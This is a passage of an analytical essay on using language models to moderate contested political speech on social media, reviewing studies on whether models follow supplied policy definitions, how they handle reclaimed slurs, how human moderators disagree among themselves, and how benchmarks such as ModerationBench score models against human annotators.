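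In a preliminary test, Fasching and Lelkes tried ten prompts on the four general-purpose models, some with specific definitions of hate speech, and ran each prompt ten times on 1,000 sentences. Each model's answers barely changed from prompt to prompt (Krippendorff's alpha was above 0.9), but the models still disagreed substantially with one another. This is encouraging for consistency across wordings, and it is also the study's best evidence that each model has a prior that prompts don't easily change. The strength of that prior is hard to judge without knowing how much the definitions differed, and Fasching and Lelkes don't print them. Several descriptions of ordinary hate speech should produce similar verdicts. A definition that protected party supporters, or one that allowed everything short of a threat, would have been a much harder test.

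### When the supplied definition contradicts the prior

Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, created the conflict deliberately. They took three sets of political texts that people had already sorted into categories and moved every definition to a different category name. The instructions might now define "rally" with the words that used to define "march". A model that follows the instructions should then label a march as a rally. These are the results for Mistral-7B, a small model, averaged over ten rearrangements:

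| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original meaning | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% | 66.2% |
| Sentences from party platforms | 3.2% | 30.3% | 66.5% |

Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times larger, followed the new definitions for 24.5% of a smaller sample of the protest and violence reports, but for none of the party-platform sentences. On all three, it too kept the original meaning more often than it followed the new one.

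The test is artificial, because no platform would define marches as rallies. It also keeps each category's boundaries and changes only the names, whereas a platform is more likely to narrow a familiar term, for example by limiting "harassment" to repeated messages. Still, the results show that a familiar name can outweigh the definition printed beside it. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, found a milder effect when they swapped the definitions of "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". GPT-4's agreement with the original labels fell from 0.42 to an average of 0.27, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. If GPT-4 had followed the swapped definitions faithfully, its score would have fallen to about zero or below.

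Mishra and colleagues also trained two small models further on the human labels. This increased adherence to the original meanings in every case, by 5 to 29 percentage points, but reliably increased adherence to the new definitions in only one case out of six. A platform that trains a model on its past decisions, as Meta reportedly has, may therefore make the model more accurate under the old policy but harder to adapt to a new one.

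Casanova and colleagues tested a more realistic conflict by giving models definitions of hate speech borrowed from other datasets. Definitions narrower than the right one made the models flag too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and the broadest definitions made them flag too many, by 9 to 13 points. Individual mistakes were harder to correct. When a model had misclassified a comment without any definition, adding definitions, examples or an automatically improved prompt corrected the mistake only 34.8% of the time, and only 20.8% of the time if the model had been more than 90% confident. The original annotators may have mislabelled some of these comments, in which case no prompt should change the model's answer. The models' stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition, so a platform can't use it to detect that a model is applying the wrong one.

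Casanova and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition matters more than the choice of model, because definitions changed accuracy by 17 points and models by 5. That would be a serious problem for the argument from priors, but the two figures don't seem comparable. The 17 points match the gap between the best and worst definitions on a single dataset of comments on Fox News stories. Averaged over the datasets, accuracy was 76.4% under the worst definition and 82.6% under the best, a gap of about 6 points, compared with about 5.5 between the best and worst models.

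### Reclaimed slurs

A post can break the wording of a rule without doing what the rule is meant to prevent. Suppose a policy bans comparing a party's supporters to filth, in order to protect people from contempt. A supporter of the imaginary Northern Party then celebrates an election win by posting "Proud to be Northern Party scum". The post breaks the rule as written, but the supporter isn't expressing contempt for anyone.

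Reclaimed slurs raise this problem in real speech, since members of a targeted group may use a slur among themselves with pride or affection. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested whether models could recognise such uses in 300 English posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay men and women respectively. At least five members of the relevant community judged each post, and the majority considered about 59% of the uses reclaimed. The audit covered four moderation systems (OpenAI's endpoint, Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard), four general-purpose models related to them, and Perspective as a baseline.

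The systems agreed poorly with the community's majority, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.10 to 0.30 over all three slurs. Kappa was highest for the slur against women. It was low for the slur against gay men, where its sign varied by model family. For the anti-Black slur, nearly every system scored below zero, and the best, Llama 3, reached only 0.04. Labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's endpoint beat that, and only after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt. Systems built for moderation did no better as a group than general-purpose models. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, though its makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots.

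With 100 posts per slur, a kappa could easily be off by 0.2 in either direction, so the slightly negative scores are best read as no agreement beyond chance. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the annotators had been told to assume that the author belonged to the group and the basic prompt didn't mention this. Only the fuller prompt, which also defined "reclaimed" and "derogatory", gave the models the same assumption, and that may explain some of the improvement under it.

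The gap between a policy and its application is clearest in Llama Guard 3. Its written policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading would not flag reclaimed uses of slurs. Yet the model flagged reclaimed uses of the anti-Black and anti-gay slurs at high rates and put them in the same hate category as derogatory uses. It seems to have reacted more to the word than to the harm the policy describes.

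Chance and Chang amended the policy text of only one system, ShieldGemma, a Google model that gives the probability that a text breaks a supplied policy. They added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation, which made the model more lenient but not much better at telling reclaimed uses from derogatory ones. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the anti-Black slur the two falls were nearly equal, at 0.15 and 0.13, and for the slur against women the probability fell further for derogatory posts than for reclaimed ones. ShieldGemma's F1 for spotting reclaimed uses rose from 0.45 to 0.64, largely because it had been flagging too many of them and now flagged fewer posts overall.

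The definitions that Chance and Chang supplied helped some of the other models and hurt Llama 3 and WildChat. Their effect on explanations was more uniform, with models using many words from the definitions whichever verdict they were defending. "Reclamatory", a word from the fuller prompt, became the most characteristic term in explanations of why a use of the anti-Black slur was derogatory. An explanation that uses a policy's vocabulary is therefore weak evidence that the policy produced the verdict.

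### What a fuller policy and better training can fix

Defenders of policy-as-prompt moderation can reasonably reply that the systems Fasching and Lelkes tested had no common policy to follow. Many of the widest disagreements concerned groups that a policy could cover in one line. An explicit list of protected characteristics would settle whether insulting college students counts as hate speech, and one more sentence could settle whether a slur inside a compliment does. Some of the apparent arbitrariness comes from differences between policies. According to Chance and Chang, OpenAI's endpoint defines hate by characteristics that include religion, and political outlook isn't among those they quote. That fits the endpoint's high score for Christians and low score for "woke people".

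Other evidence suggests that detail helps. When Majumdar and colleagues replaced short label definitions with Bluesky's fuller policy, models flagged roughly half as many random posts, which brought them closer to the human annotators, and F1 rose by up to 25%. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, He, Brandt and colleagues (2026) had four small models sort news reports into 15 kinds of political event. Adding definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases raised the average F1 from 0.457 to 0.633. On the easier question of whether an event was cooperation or conflict, F1 rose only from 0.893 to 0.914. Written rules seem to matter most where the category names are ambiguous, as they are in much contested political speech. But when He and colleagues reversed the order of the codebook entries without changing any definitions, 21.2% of the predictions on a smaller sample changed.

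A full policy reduces disagreement between models but doesn't eliminate it. Under Bluesky's full policy, gemma4 and qwen3.5 usually chose the same label, with an AC1 of 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. Agreement was also high with shorter versions of the policy, so the added detail can't fully explain it. On the 1,000 random posts, the precision and recall that Majumdar and colleagues report imply that Gemini 3.5 flagged about 33 posts and GPT-5.6 about 50. Switching from Gemini 3.5 to GPT-5.6 would therefore increase the number of flags by about half, even with the same policy and the same posts.

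Training a model to follow policies could narrow the gap further, depending on how it is trained. Mishra and colleagues trained their models on a single set of meanings, so a model could do well without using the definitions. Chakrabarti and colleagues prevented this by training CoPE on contradictory policies. Their results and OpenAI's for gpt-oss-safeguard are encouraging, but Mishra and colleagues didn't run their test on either model. Other specialised models have done worse. Llama Guard 4 remained hard to steer even with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. Shieldstral, which its developers trained to accept different policies, flagged 34% of the random posts under Bluesky's policy, compared with 10% for the general-purpose model it came from and 2.7% for the human annotators.

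This reply doesn't fully answer the ShieldGemma result. The model had the relevant rule in its prompt and became more lenient towards both kinds of post. A newer model might apply the rule more selectively, but a longer policy wouldn't identify the speaker, and the meaning of a reclaimed slur or a defiant political nickname often depends on who uses it.

Better rule-following also can't settle a case in which the rules support both verdicts. When gemma4 labeled a post "rude" and qwen3.5 labeled it safe, gemma4 more often cited the definition of rudeness, while qwen3.5 cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed these disagreements separately and agreed on which model had made the better decision only 40% of the time. Unless a platform writes a more specific rule, the verdict on posts like these depends on which model it has chosen.

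## The case that uniform verdicts are the wrong aim for contested speech

If gemma4 and qwen3.5 disagree over rudeness, a platform can get uniform verdicts by using only one of them. Critics of uniformity object that this hides a choice between values. Informed people often disagree about a political post because some care more about protecting the people it attacks and others care more about leaving room for argument. A model that always returns the same verdict puts the same value first every time, and a flip rate of zero would not show that the platform had made that choice.

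The critics want platforms to say whose judgement they are following, and to give hard cases more time and context. A post still has to stay up or come down, and the critics don't want platforms to decide at random.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Developers usually train a classifier on the majority's answer. If three of five annotators call a post toxic, developers train the classifier on "toxic" and discard the two dissenting labels. *Perspectives in Play* (2025) describes a tradition called perspectivism, whose researchers keep every label because they regard disagreement as real variation in human judgement. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) applies the idea to political judgements and separates disagreement that a better study design could reduce from disagreement that follows annotators' identities.

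Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, turned this idea into a way of reaching decisions. They used 107,620 social media comments, with toxicity ratings from 0 to 4 by five annotators each. The 17,280 annotators had also given their gender, race, political affiliation and other details. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, annotators disagreed with each other 35.9% of the time. The method has four steps:

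1. The platform fills the seats of a jury by describing who should sit in them, for example six liberals and six conservatives.
2. The program draws annotators who fit those descriptions and predicts how each would rate the new post. It combines a language model with the kind of recommender system that predicts how a viewer will rate a film.
3. It averages the jurors' predicted ratings, repeats this with 100 juries of the same composition, and takes the median result.
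4. It reports the verdict along with the split among jurors and the share of juries that reached the opposite result. It can also find the smallest change in the jury's composition that would reverse the verdict.

The predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. The error was 0.81 when the program used only the groups an annotator belonged to. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which is a reason not to treat "conservatives" or "women" as having a single view.

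Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. Across the 16 juries they could analyse, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. Annotators had disagreed more often about the comments whose verdicts changed (46.4% of the time) than about the rest (37.2%). Some of the changes may have come from the program rather than the jury, since the comparison varied both. The moderators mainly added non-white and non-binary jurors and left the shares of liberals and conservatives about as they were, so the experiment also can't show what a different political balance would do.

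Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, examined who benefits from the choice of judges. They used 16,221 Americans' opinions on whether to remove various comments to simulate moderation teams with different memberships. When men's share of a team rose from 10% to 90%, the team removed 12% of the toxicity that women perceived, down from 22.5%. A team that mirrored the US population still did less for Black respondents than for any other racial group.

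Neither study gave its judges a platform's policy to apply. They were reporting their own standards, so some of the differences might shrink under a detailed rule. The studies are better evidence that somebody has to choose a standard than that people would disagree this much when applying one.

### Context, appeals and the EFF's position

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, is more concerned with people whose posts a platform wrongly removes. In 2020, as platforms adopted automated moderation during the pandemic, it argued that such moderation should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, accept that automated moderation is now permanent and ask under what conditions companies should use it. They call its failures "a predictable consequence" of using software for huge numbers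 of difficult judgements that depend on language, culture and identity.

EFF recommends that automated systems help human moderators without replacing them. Software could flag and prioritise posts, while people interpret context and handle sensitive cases. Users should be able to appeal, explain the context, and get a prompt decision from a human moderator. EFF also wants companies to disclose when they use automation and to audit it regularly for bias. It asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation or dictate technical choices that favour or disfavour particular speech.

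EFF also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards under which companies should automate removals only when they have high confidence in the quality and accuracy of the process. That condition is hard to meet for contested political speech, because there is often no agreement on what should be removed.

EFF grants that automation can spare people from reviewing horrific material for low pay, and that AI models might become more precise over time. Much of its evidence comes from older systems, such as algorithms for detecting terrorist content that, according to leaked Meta documents, wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. A language model with the full policy in its prompt may do far better, but its decisions would still need the appeal process when the decisive fact, such as who is using a reclaimed slur, isn't in the post.

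People can't review everything, so a platform that followed this advice would need a way to find the sensitive cases. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested whether disagreement within a panel of models could help. The panel was five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, each with a prompt that emphasised one of harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law. Each copy gave a verdict and a justification, and a program measured how similar the justifications were. Wawer and Chudziak were most interested in comments where the copies gave similar reasons but reached different verdicts. In one such comment, the writer complained that "these people" had lost touch with reality and were destroying everything "we" had built. The harm and community norms prompts produced verdicts to remove it, while the free expression and law prompts produced verdicts to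 keep it.

On 1,000 comments from a public hate speech dataset, human annotators disagreed most about this kind of case, with an average disagreement of 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.73 where the copies differed in both reasons and verdicts, and 0.34 where at least four copies agreed but for dissimilar reasons. Wawer and Chudziak also tried to identify the quarter of comments that divided people most. Their method had an F1 of 0.59, a modest improvement over 0.50 for a measure based only on how the panel's votes split and about 0.40 for flagging every comment. The panel split on 762 of the 1,000 comments, too many to send to people, although the sample was stratified and ordinary posts might cause fewer splits.

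A panel like this can suggest which posts need a person's attention, but it shouldn't replace human reviewers. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) found that language models struggled to reproduce how human annotators disagreed.

### A faked video and two readings of one sentence

In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a short, apparently AI-generated video of a Labour Party councillor in Scotland. In it, the councillor appears to say that refugees are welcome "even if they rape our women", because white people commit rape too. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician* (2026), the real councillor was among the counter-protesters who had rejected claims that housing asylum seekers in hotels endangered women. The councillor and one other person reported the video and then appealed, but Meta's systems never sent it to a human reviewer. The company's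 experts considered it only after the Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, selected the case.

Meta's hateful conduct rule protects refugees from its most serious category of attack, which includes calling them sexual predators or violent criminals. It exempts claims about less than half of a group, and claims about groups that a post describes as having carried out violent or sexual crimes. On a plain reading, "refugees are rapists" breaks the rule but "some refugees are rapists" does not, so the verdict depended on which claim the video made.

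In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta said that the video made a claim about the actions of "some refugees" and did not equate all or most of them with criminals. Meta left it up. The Oversight Board (2026) overruled the company on September 17 in a decision of the same title. Its majority found that the video accused refugees "as an entire group". A minority thought the video targeted the councillor's alleged views, not all or most refugees, and that the threshold for removal should be higher because it was political speech.

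The sentence partly supports each reading. "They" refers back to "refugees" without qualification, which favours the majority's reading. But few listeners would take the remark about white people as an accusation against most white people, and if that half of the sentence refers only to some white people, the other half could refer only to some refugees. The minority can also point out that the video attributes an absurd opinion to a politician to ridicule the politician.

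The ridicule also relies on the unstated idea that refugees are likely to commit rape. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments like this, which leave the audience to supply a premise. It suggests that a community can come to take such a premise for granted if people keep accepting it without discussion. On that view, a reviewer who considers only explicit claims will miss part of what the video communicates.

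Meta and the Board had already disagreed over a similar post. A German page had published an AI-generated image with text saying that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta's *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants Bundle* (2025) records that Meta found no violation. The Oversight Board overruled Meta in April 2025, again with a minority dissenting. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation for repeated disagreement. A model that applied either side's reading to every similar post would have a flip rate of zero.

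### Predictability and favouritism

Defenders of uniform verdicts reply that users need to know in advance what they may say. Deliberation can take too long to help them. The Board decided about ten months after the video appeared, and Scotland held an election in the meantime. The Board also says it cannot hear every appeal. Users whose appeals it doesn't hear depend on the ordinary system, where similar posts should get similar verdicts.

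Discretion also makes room for favouritism. Suppose the imaginary platform replaces its policy with a 12-person jury of party supporters. For either post in the mirrored pair, 90% of the attacked party's supporters would vote to remove it, as would 20% of the rival party's. These are the average numbers of votes for removal:

| Jury | "Northern Party voters are a disease" | "Southern Party voters are a disease" |
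|---|---|---|
| 6 Northern, 6 Southern | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 4 Northern, 8 Southern | 5.2 | 8.0 |

The balanced jury would usually remove both posts. If two seats moved to the Southern Party, the jury would usually leave up the attack on Northern voters and remove the attack on Southern voters, even though no juror had changed their mind. Applying the platform's written policy would have removed both.

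Gordon and colleagues warn of this danger too. Whoever composes a jury could deliberately exclude a relevant group, they write, and a platform could use juries to avoid taking a position and escape blame for the results. They propose that platforms publish each jury's composition, which would help outsiders spot a lopsided jury but wouldn't settle what the right balance is. A jury can also be biased without anyone intending it. In Chen and Lee's simulations, a group generally gained protection as its share of the team grew, because its members had their own views about what to remove.

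Uniform application also carries the risk that everyone will repeat the same mistake. In the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon* (2022), about 40 moderators had decided that a post depicting ethnic Serbs as rats did not violate Meta's policy. They seem to have thought that the policy required an explicit comparison. Meta eventually removed the post, and the Board overturned the original decision to leave it up. The moderators' agreement was not evidence that they were right, but it made the misreading easy to identify, and one clarification could correct them all.

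For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) held workshops with 33 practitioners, who agreed that good moderation is consistent and takes account of context. A platform can do both if it decides in advance which context matters and considers it for everyone. A jury can be consistent in the same sense if its composition is fixed and the same for both parties. The critics have a good case against hiding the choice of values, but a much weaker one against applying that choice uniformly once the platform has made it.

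### Disagreements about facts, meaning and rules

How much disagreement a platform should tolerate depends on what people are disagreeing about. The UK case involved three different questions.

Some of the dispute was about facts. Meta thought the video was comedic and unlikely to deceive the public, so it saw no need for an AI label. The Board's majority wanted a "High Risk AI" label. A survey could help to establish whether viewers believed the video. A moderator may need such facts before applying a rule, but neither the moderator nor a model can get them by reading the rule more carefully.

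Whether the sentence accused refugees in general or only some of them was a question about meaning. This part of the dispute is about applying the policy, because the judges accept the same rule and differ over whether the words fall under it. Precedents and drafting can narrow such disputes. In earlier advice about posts that link nationalities with crimes, the Oversight Board suggested that "all" or "the" before a group's name could signal a generalisation. Neither word comes before "refugees" in the video, so a model using only that test might reach the same conclusion as Meta.

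Other disagreements were about what the rules should be. The Board found Meta's rules on labelling deepfakes inadequate and wanted heavier penalties for accounts that share harmful deepfakes. The minority's call for a higher threshold for political speech was also at least partly about what the rules should be. A better reading of Meta's existing policy can't resolve these disputes, and a model that produced a stable answer to them would be making policy.

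Annotators' labels usually mix all three. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that people may have disagreed about the comment on "these people" because their values differed or because they hadn't been told who "these people" were. Before treating a disagreement as a conflict of values, a platform could supply the missing context and ask again. If annotators still disagree about what the words mean, the platform could add a sentence to the policy saying, for instance, whether "refugees" with no qualifier means the whole group. It would then be fair to count a model's changing verdicts on such posts as errors.

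## How far models agree with moderators, and moderators with one another

A model that disagrees with a moderator about a post may not be wrong, because a second moderator might have agreed with the model. Any score for how well models match moderators therefore needs a human baseline, which is how often moderators working from the same rules match one another.

### Disputes among Reddit's moderators

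The largest record of such disagreement comes from Reddit, where volunteers moderate each community, or subreddit, under its own rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.3 million log entries from 24 subreddits that had chosen to publish their moderation logs. Most of these subreddits were political or controversial, such as r/moderatepolitics, r/conspiracy and r/socialism. The entries cover the five years up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so language models probably influenced few of the decisions.

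About one case in seven was a gray-area case. In 87% of these disputes a bot acted first and a human last, nearly always with the bot removing a comment and the human restoring it. One bot removed a comment because its filter for a banned topic found "tren" inside "entrenched". Reversals like this show how crude the filters were, but they are weak evidence about whether two people reading the same rule would disagree.

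It is harder to tell how often people overruled each other, because the study's counts seem to conflict. Disputes among humans only accounted for 54% of the actions in disputed cases, but just 8% of disputes both began and ended with a human. Both figures can be right only if disputes among humans averaged about fourteen times as many actions as other disputes, which seems unlikely. Depending on which count is right, people overruled people in somewhere between 1% and 7% of all cases.

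Even the higher figure probably understates how often moderators would disagree if asked, because many decisions are never reviewed. In the political subreddits, filters removed comments containing words such as "idiot", including one whose writer was describing their own behaviour. Moderators rarely reversed those removals, so they appear in the log as undisputed.

The reasons given for decisions suggest that human judgement matters most for trolling, hate speech, harassment and brigading (users of one community descending on another), which were all more common in disputed cases. Trolling, for example, accounted for almost 10% of disputed cases but only 5% of undisputed ones. Rules about formatting and links caused few disputes. However, only about a sixth of the comments had a usable reason attached. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator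 for 51 days longer on average. Alipour and colleagues see this as experienced moderators correcting less experienced ones, but it could also mean that junior moderators are reluctant to overrule senior ones.

### Models on the disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues then tested six models on 24,000 of these cases, half of them disputed and half ending in removal. Each model received the subreddit's name, description and rules along with the comment. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for removals and the F1 for approvals. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5.

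| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Undisputed, bot involved | Disputed, humans only | Disputed, bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

No model did noticeably better than chance on cases where humans had disagreed. All six models are now old, and several were small even when new, so current models might score higher. But it isn't clear what a higher score would mean, because Alipour and colleagues treated the last action in each case as the correct one. In a dispute over whether to keep or remove a comment, at least one moderator has taken each side, so a higher score would show that the model agreed more often with whoever acted last.

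Scores on undisputed cases are also low, and a likely reason is that the comment often doesn't contain the information that decided the case. For example, moderators removed a comment that read "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" About 40% of the comments in the log were there because moderators had put a whole thread under review. Alipour and colleagues left these out when they analysed moderators' reasons. If any remained in the test, the model had to guess at a decision that had nothing to do with the comment's wording.

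The researchers trained a separate classifier to measure how much a comment's text helped predict the final action. The text helped less in disputes among humans than in undisputed human decisions, and more where a human had reversed a bot. They conclude that better models may not be enough to resolve such cases. That follows if the model sees only the comment, but a model that could also read the thread would have more information. Local custom also mattered, with Llama 70B's estimated agreement with moderators on disputed cases typically ranging from 46% to 60% depending on the subreddit.

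### Independent judgements of the same posts

A better baseline comes from giving the same posts to several people who can't see each other's answers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) did this with tweets in several languages and found only moderate agreement on hate speech. For scams, which were rare, the annotators gave the same answer more than 97% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges, averaged 0.25.

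Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, compared human and model judgments of 520 posts that Bluesky's moderators had labelled "rude" and 786 random posts with no label. Two of the researchers independently judged each post against Bluesky's one-sentence definition of rudeness, as did seven models. Any two of the three human judges (the two researchers and Bluesky's moderators) agreed on 83% to 92% of posts, and the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91%. If everyone flagged about as many posts as Bluesky did, both ranges correspond to kappas (agreement corrected for chance) of roughly 0.65 to 0.8.

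On this test the models agreed with Bluesky's moderators about as closely as the researchers did. The test was fairly easy, though, since most of the random posts were probably harmless. It also didn't always measure GPT-5's own judgement. The company hosting GPT-5 used a content filter that didn't apply Bluesky's definition. The filter blocked 136 of the posts, about one in ten, and Chou and colleagues counted each blocked post as a "yes". No model came first on all three labels tested, which were rudeness, intolerance and threats.

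### ModerationBench

Majumdar and colleagues built a broader test, ModerationBench, from four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts. The first is a random sample. The second contains posts that Bluesky had already labelled, spread evenly over nine labels. The third contains unlabelled posts that closely resemble those in the second, chosen to find violations that Bluesky had missed. The fourth comes from verified organisations such as news outlets, universities and governments, and tests for false alarms.

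Two of the researchers independently judged every post safe or unsafe under Bluesky's definitions, and their kappa was 0.813. They resolved disagreements through discussion or a third researcher's decision. The table gives the best model's F1 with the full policy in its prompt.

| Set | Judged unsafe | Initial disagreements | Best model's F1 | Bluesky's system, F1 | Annotator's F1 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
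| Random | 2.7% | 31 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.64–0.78 |
| Already labelled | 83.7% | 163 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Similar but unlabelled | 34.6% | 120 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| Organisations | 0% | 0 | – | – | – |

The last column shows the annotators' estimated scores by the same standard. Whenever the two annotators disagreed, exactly one of them matched the final label, so they made 31 errors between them on the random posts, or about 15 each. Their F1 depends on how many of those errors were missed violations. By this estimate, the best model, Gemini 3.5, scored below a human annotator on all three sets that contained violations. The gap was about 0.08 on the third set and between 0.04 and 0.18 on the random posts. The comparison favours the annotators because they helped set the final labels.

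The headline F1 scores, 0.60 for Gemini 3.5 and 0.22 for Bluesky's own system, are based on very few posts. The published figures fit a test in which Gemini caught 16 of 24 violations and wrongly flagged 13 posts. The annotators found 27 violations in the full set of a thousand posts, so a few posts seem to have dropped out before scoring. GPT-5.6 caught 14 violations and wrongly flagged 31 posts, for an F1 of 0.41. Bluesky's system caught 3 and wrongly flagged no posts. This is good evidence that the models find more violations than Bluesky's system does, but the two-violation gap between Gemini and GPT could easily be chance.

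The scores on the other sets also need careful interpretation. Bluesky necessarily scores zero on the third set because the researchers chose only posts it hadn't labelled. On the second set, the models' F1 of 0.92 is barely higher than the 0.91 that flagging every post would earn. Bluesky had labelled about 160 posts in that set that the annotators judged safe, and Gemini 3.5 flagged roughly two thirds of those too.

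### How much policy to give the model

Models flagged fewer random posts with Bluesky's full policy than with the label definitions alone. To see which parts of the policy mattered, Majumdar and colleagues also tried adding only the rationale or only the enforcement details. The enforcement details helped most reliably, raising F1 on random posts for every model. The rationale helped some models and slightly increased flagging in others.

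The researchers adapted the prompt's key instructions for political posts, a few sentences in all, from Bluesky's transparency report. The models were supposed to allow harsh political criticism and crude language that isn't aimed at anyone, but to label attacks on people over protected characteristics. The annotators used a separate codebook with extra decision rules on subjects such as political criticism, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from differences between the codebook and the prompt.

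Another test replaced the detailed rules with examples of past decisions, ten for each label. With typical examples, Gemini 3.5 scored 0.59 on random posts, almost the same as with the full policy, but processing the examples cost nearly three times as much. Examples chosen for their similarity to the post under review worked badly. Averaged over ten models, the share of safe random posts wrongly flagged rose from 13.6% with typical examples to 28.7% with similar ones, and many of the extra flags were for rudeness. Including ten similar rude posts may make a model more likely to label the post under review as rude too.

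Specialised safety models did worse than general-purpose ones. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, had an F1 of 0.14 on random posts when it used that list. With Bluesky's policy it scored 0.24, while Llama 4 Scout, a general-purpose model, scored 0.44. Llama Guard also flagged 15% of the organisations' posts under its own list and 4% under Bluesky's policy. With the full policy, the four leading models that Majumdar and colleagues compared flagged none of these posts.

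### Why people couldn't settle the models' disagreements

Majumdar and colleagues counted how often gemma4 and qwen3.5 quoted each rule to justify their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had already labelled. The rank correlation between the two models' counts was 0.82 when they chose the same label and 0.58 when they chose different ones (1 would mean that both ranked the rules identically by how often they cited them). The disagreements look more like different readings of the policy than random noise, although a model's quotations may not reveal what led to its verdict.

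*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark of 2,166 image-and-text cases, found that models could often spot material relevant to a rule but had much more trouble working out how rules interact, whether the evidence was sufficient, and how the outcome should change once missing context was supplied. The benchmark doesn't focus on political argument, but judging a post that is rude under one rule and protected as criticism under another requires the same skills.

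Two of Majumdar's team then reviewed the disagreements between gemma4 and qwen3.5. For each post, they picked the better decision or said that both or neither were good. Their kappa was 0.27, far below the 0.813 for the whole benchmark. One reason is that two capable models had already disagreed on these posts, so most of the easy cases were gone. Another is that the reviewers had four options. For the crude insult to Christ, one reviewer accepted both models' labels and the other preferred gemma4's, which counts as a disagreement even though both thought gemma4's label acceptable.

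The reviewers preferred gemma4's decision in 89% of cases where it labeled a post sexual and qwen3.5 labeled it pornographic. They were much more divided over whether a post was rude or safe, and these disputes are the closest to political quarrels.

ModerationBench has gaps that matter especially for political speech. No expert moderators annotated the posts, though Majumdar and colleagues say expert judgement would be particularly useful for political and other subjective categories. The models and annotators saw each post without its thread, so they couldn't tell whether a harsh reply was responding to a harsher post. The researchers didn't test whether the models' readings systematically disadvantaged any group. As researchers reuse the benchmark, its posts and labels could end up in later models' training data.

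### From GPT-3.5 to "System One" models

Earlier tests on Reddit had shown how much the result depends on the choice of sample. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 subreddits and 1,000 comments from each, half of which moderators had removed. In the median subreddit, it matched the moderators 64% of the time, with a precision of 83% and a recall of 40%. It matched them 82% of the time on r/movies but 39%, worse than chance, on r/askscience, where judging a comment often takes expert knowledge.

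They then repeated the test with comments in their natural proportions, about 2% of which moderators had removed. Average accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, while precision fell to 6.2%. The averages imply that in both tests the model flagged about 9% of the comments that moderators had left up. Precision fell because those comments now made up about 98% of the sample, so the incorrect flags far outnumbered the correct ones.

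Some of those false alarms were probably the moderators' oversights. Kumar and colleagues reviewed the model's errors on r/worldnews and agreed with the model on 48% of the comments it had flagged and moderators had left up, but on only 16% of the removed comments it had missed. One flagged comment that stayed up was a plain personal insult, which the subreddit's rules forbade. Moderators may never have read a comment that is still online, so low precision can partly reflect their workload. Missing context caused other errors. When the researchers added the comment that a user was replying to, GPT-3.5 corrected 35% of its mistakes.

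In more recent tests, the model must also name the broken rule. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 13,371 violations from 1,989 Reddit communities with a comment that followed the rule in the same discussion. The model picks the rule that a comment broke or answers "none". Always answering "none" would score 50%.

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, report that GPT-5.2, no longer a leading model, scored 55.0% when given only the comment and 57.7% when also given its full context. With only the comment, it found the right rule for 41% of violations and correctly cleared 69% of the other comments. With full context, it scored 69% on civility rules but only 54% on bans on politics and 53% on hate speech rules, close to what it would have scored by never flagging anything.

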